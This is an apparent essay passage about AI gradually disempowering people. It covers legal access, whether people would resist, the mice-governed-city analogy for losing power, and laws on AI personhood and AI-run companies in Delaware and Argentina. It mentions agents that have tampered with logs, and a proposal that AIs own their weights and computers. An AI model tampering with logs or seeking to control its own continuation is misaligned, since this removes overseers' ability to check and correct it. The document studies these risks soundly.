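AI makes law harder to use, but it could also give these defendants a good lawyer for almost nothing, which would be a large improvement for people who cannot afford one now. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would then be unable to take part in the legal system without AI, but most people already need professional help with a tax appeal. A greater danger is that the company suing a defendant may also have supplied the defendant's AI adviser. Legislators could deal with part of the problem as Parliament did in 1733, by requiring a summary that people can read and a minimum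 time to reply.

### Whether people would resist

These scenarios assume that people would let all this happen. Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that *Gradual Disempowerment* counts only the feedback that makes the problem worse. In its account, AI spreads and institutions adapt to it without serious opposition. But people act on what they expect. For example, rumours that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. Jedlička thinks that people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise against it long before it could do so, and that the resulting conflict could change the course of events more than the technology does.

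The American statutes against AI personhood are a small example of early resistance. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), the sponsor of another such bill says that AI should have no more rights than a hammer.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to resist but think they would probably fail. Companies that gain from replacing workers will spend part of the gain on lobbying and advertising, and a country that holds back on replacing them may fall behind its rivals. This argument seems weakest for the early years, when people can still strike, refuse to serve and vote out a government.

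A different objection is that institutions have often protected people they did not need. Parliament freed the slaves in 1833 after a campaign by Britons who mostly had nothing to gain. Governments pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again, and workers accept this partly because they love their parents and expect to grow old themselves. But the slaves and the pensioners both had supporters with some power. Kulveit's argument is most worrying if nobody with power has a reason to care about the people who are not needed.

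In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether the law would hold in a city that legally belongs to its mice. The mice govern by running over a board marked with different options, and the people must obey the result. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the people to take over, though they admit that such predictions are never certain.

A city whose law let mice make its decisions might never need to break that law to take power from them. Because mice cannot write, people would have to write the options. They could let the mice choose whether a new bridge should be blue or green and make every other decision themselves. Politicians would be in much the same position if they asked AIs which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Duvenaud gives the example of kings, who once had absolute power and became figureheads.

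Yet the British royal family has kept its palaces and a large income for centuries after losing its power, and infants own houses. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recounts how New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, after a struggle of more than a hundred years. Law can evidently protect those who cannot enforce it, as long as the people who can enforce it want to. The mice have nobody like that, and whether humans would depends on what AIs turn out to want, which is partly up to the engineers who build them.

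### Who holds legal powers over AI systems now

For now, people and companies hold legal power over AI systems. The law treats an AI as a tool or product that cannot own anything. If an AI agent causes harm, a court can hold the company that built or used it responsible. Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that courts can do this without treating the AI as a person, according to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), the European Union has dropped an earlier idea of "electronic personhood".

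The best argument for giving AIs some of the legal rights and duties of persons concerns AIs without an owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after everyone responsible for it has gone. Someone it harmed would have nobody to sue. Maritime law solved a similar problem by letting courts seize a ship and hear claims against the ship itself, and courts could do the same with the AI and its money.

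Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the largest American companies are registered, has drafted a law for companies run entirely by AI. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) explain in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that an AI agent would manage the company's daily affairs and could direct it to buy property, take on debts and sue. (Nay's firm is the state's partner in the project, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.) Each company would have a single member, either a person or another company, that must keep it supplied with capital but would not normally be liable for its debts.

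Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, describes the bill's safeguards. A committee of officials would admit companies to a 30-month trial. Each AI would have to check its actions against set limits, keep a detailed log and tell its trading partners that it is an AI. Critics say that fines do not deter software the way prison deters a director, and that agents have already tampered with logs elsewhere. The legislature is due to consider the bill in January 2027, and it needs a three-fifths vote in each house.

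Company fees and taxes already provide about a third of Delaware's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that income from AI-run companies is part of the reason for the proposal. This is a small example of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, since a government that depends on revenue from such companies has a reason to write laws that suit them.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a more radical plan in June 2026. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that his "non-human corporation" could have human shareholders but would not need any. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that it would give AIs a master key to the economy and leave nobody to send to prison. Milei answered that the state could more easily fine, disable or dissolve an AI inside the legal system than one outside it.

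The bill itself is less clear. elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria* quotes the bill's definition of an automated company as one that needs no employees for its ordinary operation, but Lopušek says in a personal blog post, *Sme pripravení na nové virtuálne entity v našich životoch?*, that the text still requires a human administrator. A Senate committee resumed debate on the bill in August, according to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026).

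The rules on who can own such companies matter more than whether an AI runs them. If every AI-run company has a human owner at the end of the chain of ownership, its profits still belong to people. But if AI-run companies can own one another, the profits might never reach a person, and human wealth could then decline as the aristocracy's did.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes much stronger rights for AIs. They would be legal persons who own their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the computers they need to run. The paper compares these property rights to a person's right to bodily integrity, but leaves the exact terms to public debate. Taken literally, the proposal would stop creditors and tax offices from ever seizing an AI's computers, although they could still take a family's house.
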